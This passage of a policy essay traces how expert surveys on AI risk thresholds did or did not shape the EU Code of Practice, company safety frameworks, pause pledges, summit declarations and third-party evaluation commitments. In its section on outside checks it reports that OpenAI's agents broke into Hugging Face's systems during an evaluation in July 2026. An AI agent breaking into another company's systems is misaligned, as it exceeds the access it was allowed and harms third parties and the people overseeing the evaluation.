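The closest match in wording is between the second draft and the Oxford memo on risk tiers. The draft allowed companies to define tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm, and the memo recommends much the same three bases, in order of preference. But the memo came out in 2025, after the draft, and doesn't give the date of the Oxford meeting. The drafters may have heard the idea from the Oxford group, the group may have taken it from the draft, or both may have drawn on the same discussions.

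### Formal comments left clearer traces

The drafters acknowledged that comments influenced their drafts. They received 354 submissions on the first draft. According to the second draft, some respondents objected to a rule that a company's report to the AI Office must match what it used for its internal decisions, because they feared that lawyers would make staff seek approval before researching risks. The drafters removed the rule. They also added measures to clarify the role of risk tiers after respondents found the requirements for safety frameworks unclear.

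The European Commission (2025) likewise attributes improvements in the third draft to feedback on the second. These comments were more useful to the drafters than a general survey because they concerned particular clauses. Drafters cannot work out what to change from an expert's agreement that thresholds should be "justified".

The second draft also came closer than the final Code to a common threshold. It said that companies should, where possible, define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", and that they should follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. The final measure on acceptance criteria contains neither provision. Comparable tiers would have let the AI Office see whether one company tolerated ten times as much risk as another. The published record doesn't explain why the drafters dropped them.

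### What happened to the Seoul promise?

In May 2024 the companies promised to publish their own thresholds, and ministers said they aimed to develop proposals together. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were among the companies that had published frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the governments produced no common threshold.

In *AI risk thresholds*, its recommendations for the summit, the Centre for Future Generations asked governments to agree that international thresholds are needed, to adopt interim thresholds and standard terminology, and to set up national regulators by the end of 2025. It suggested that the interim thresholds cover capabilities such as self-replication and include a limit on training compute. It pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus when experimental data are scarce.

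The OECD and UK AI Security Institute's session in Paris made some progress on terminology. The OECD's summary includes a table defining types of threshold, with a warning that the definitions are not universally accepted. The main declaration of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, set no risk threshold.

The declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was voluntary, focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and did not set a common risk threshold either. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and to further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. That could help them respond to an accident, but they did not agree on how much risk to accept. No common threshold appears to have followed by early October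 2026.

A lack of evidence only partly explains this, because governments could have adopted a provisional limit and revised it later. They also had different priorities. The French organisers wanted concrete actions from their summit, but not necessarily on catastrophic risk, and the US government became more hostile to regulation after January 2025.

The expert exercises didn't give ministers a ready-made limit with broad support among experts, either. Respondents to the OECD survey were not asked for a level of risk, and the full results came out six months after the summit where ministers had hoped to have proposals. The Berkeley team proposed numbers, but only in the month of the summit.

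### Pausing: companies moved away from the experts

In the 2023 survey, 92% of experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The OECD's respondents gave weaker support to pausing when a company can't put adequate mitigations in place.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had taken a similar step in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

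Both changes rest on an argument about competition. If a careful company pauses for six months and its nearest competitor is three months behind, the world gets at most three months before a less careful company builds an equally capable model and takes the lead. If the competitor were two years behind, the world would get the full six months. On this view, a pause by one company only makes sense if that company is well ahead.

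The argument's weakness is that each company judges its own lead. If three companies each believe the others are close behind, none will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Some experts in the mitigations survey had predicted that competition would keep companies from stopping.

The survey questions didn't cover whether a company should pause alone while competitors continue, so the results don't directly address Anthropic's argument. Still, the policy moved in the opposite direction from what the experts generally preferred. Any effect the surveys had on Anthropic was too weak to outweigh competition.

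### GPT-6 Astra: restrict the model or withhold it?

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is harder to compare with expert opinion. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, and it began the release two days later.

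OpenAI's case for releasing the model depended on restricting what users could do with it. The public version refuses advanced requests related to cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later.

Whether the experts would have approved depends on what kind of threshold "Critical" is. If it is a capability threshold in the OECD survey's sense, respondents most favoured adding safeguards, and pausing work that lacks adequate controls also fits their views. If it is a red line, they wanted the company to stop regardless of its safeguards. The immediate halt in the survey on mitigations would have been stricter than what OpenAI did.

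OpenAI treated Critical as a point at which it needed stronger safeguards. That decision fits the companies' approach since 2023, so the OECD survey need not have influenced it. The survey also can't show whether the safeguards were good enough, because its respondents agreed that nobody yet knew which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities.

### Outside checks: companies moved towards the experts

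External verification was the most popular idea in the OECD survey, and 98% of respondents to the 2023 survey wanted outside audits before deployment. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

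This is the best match between expert opinion and company policy, and the surveys came first. But the idea is older than the OECD survey and not unique to any of the surveys. Uuk and colleagues list 2023 documents from the White House and the UK government among their sources for third-party audits.

More recent events also explain the timing better, since they gave companies reasons to invite evaluators in regardless of the surveys. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Outside researchers investigated the attack in August. Amodei's essay presenting his proposal argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry.

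The commitments also fall short of what the experts wanted. OECD respondents preferred accredited evaluators and thresholds that governments could enforce. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or end the arrangement. It may also let them check whether a model has crossed a threshold but still set that threshold itself.

### Effects that leave no citation

Supporters of these exercises can reasonably argue that much of their value does not show up in citations. For example, the OECD survey and the Paris session gave people a common set of terms to start from. Officials need to know what each company means by a term like "red line" before they can compare two companies' thresholds.

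Policymakers show little sign of having adopted those terms, though. The final Code refers to "systemic risk tiers" and "acceptance criteria", and participants in Athens used "red line" for bans on particular uses of AI as well as for capabilities. The exercises may have made people more aware of these differences in terminology without removing them.

Contacts between researchers and officials are easier to document than their influence on policy. The OECD's record of the November 2024 meeting lists an official from the German Chancellery as a co-chair, and delegates to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, were welcome to attend. In Paris, the EU AI Office discussed thresholds with companies and researchers while the Code was still in draft. A conversation at either meeting could have changed an official's mind or stopped a bad idea before it reached a draft, but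 neither effect would appear in a published text.

After hearing the survey's results, the OECD's expert group discussed its next projects and settled on scenarios for how AI capabilities might develop and affect different sectors. Thresholds were not its main priority, though the scenarios might help someone set them later.

Researchers could test these indirect effects by interviewing the people who drafted the Code and the company frameworks. They would need to ask which ideas the drafters first came across in a survey or workshop, and how the text would have differed without those ideas. Earlier drafts and meeting notes would help, since people tend to forget where they first heard an idea.
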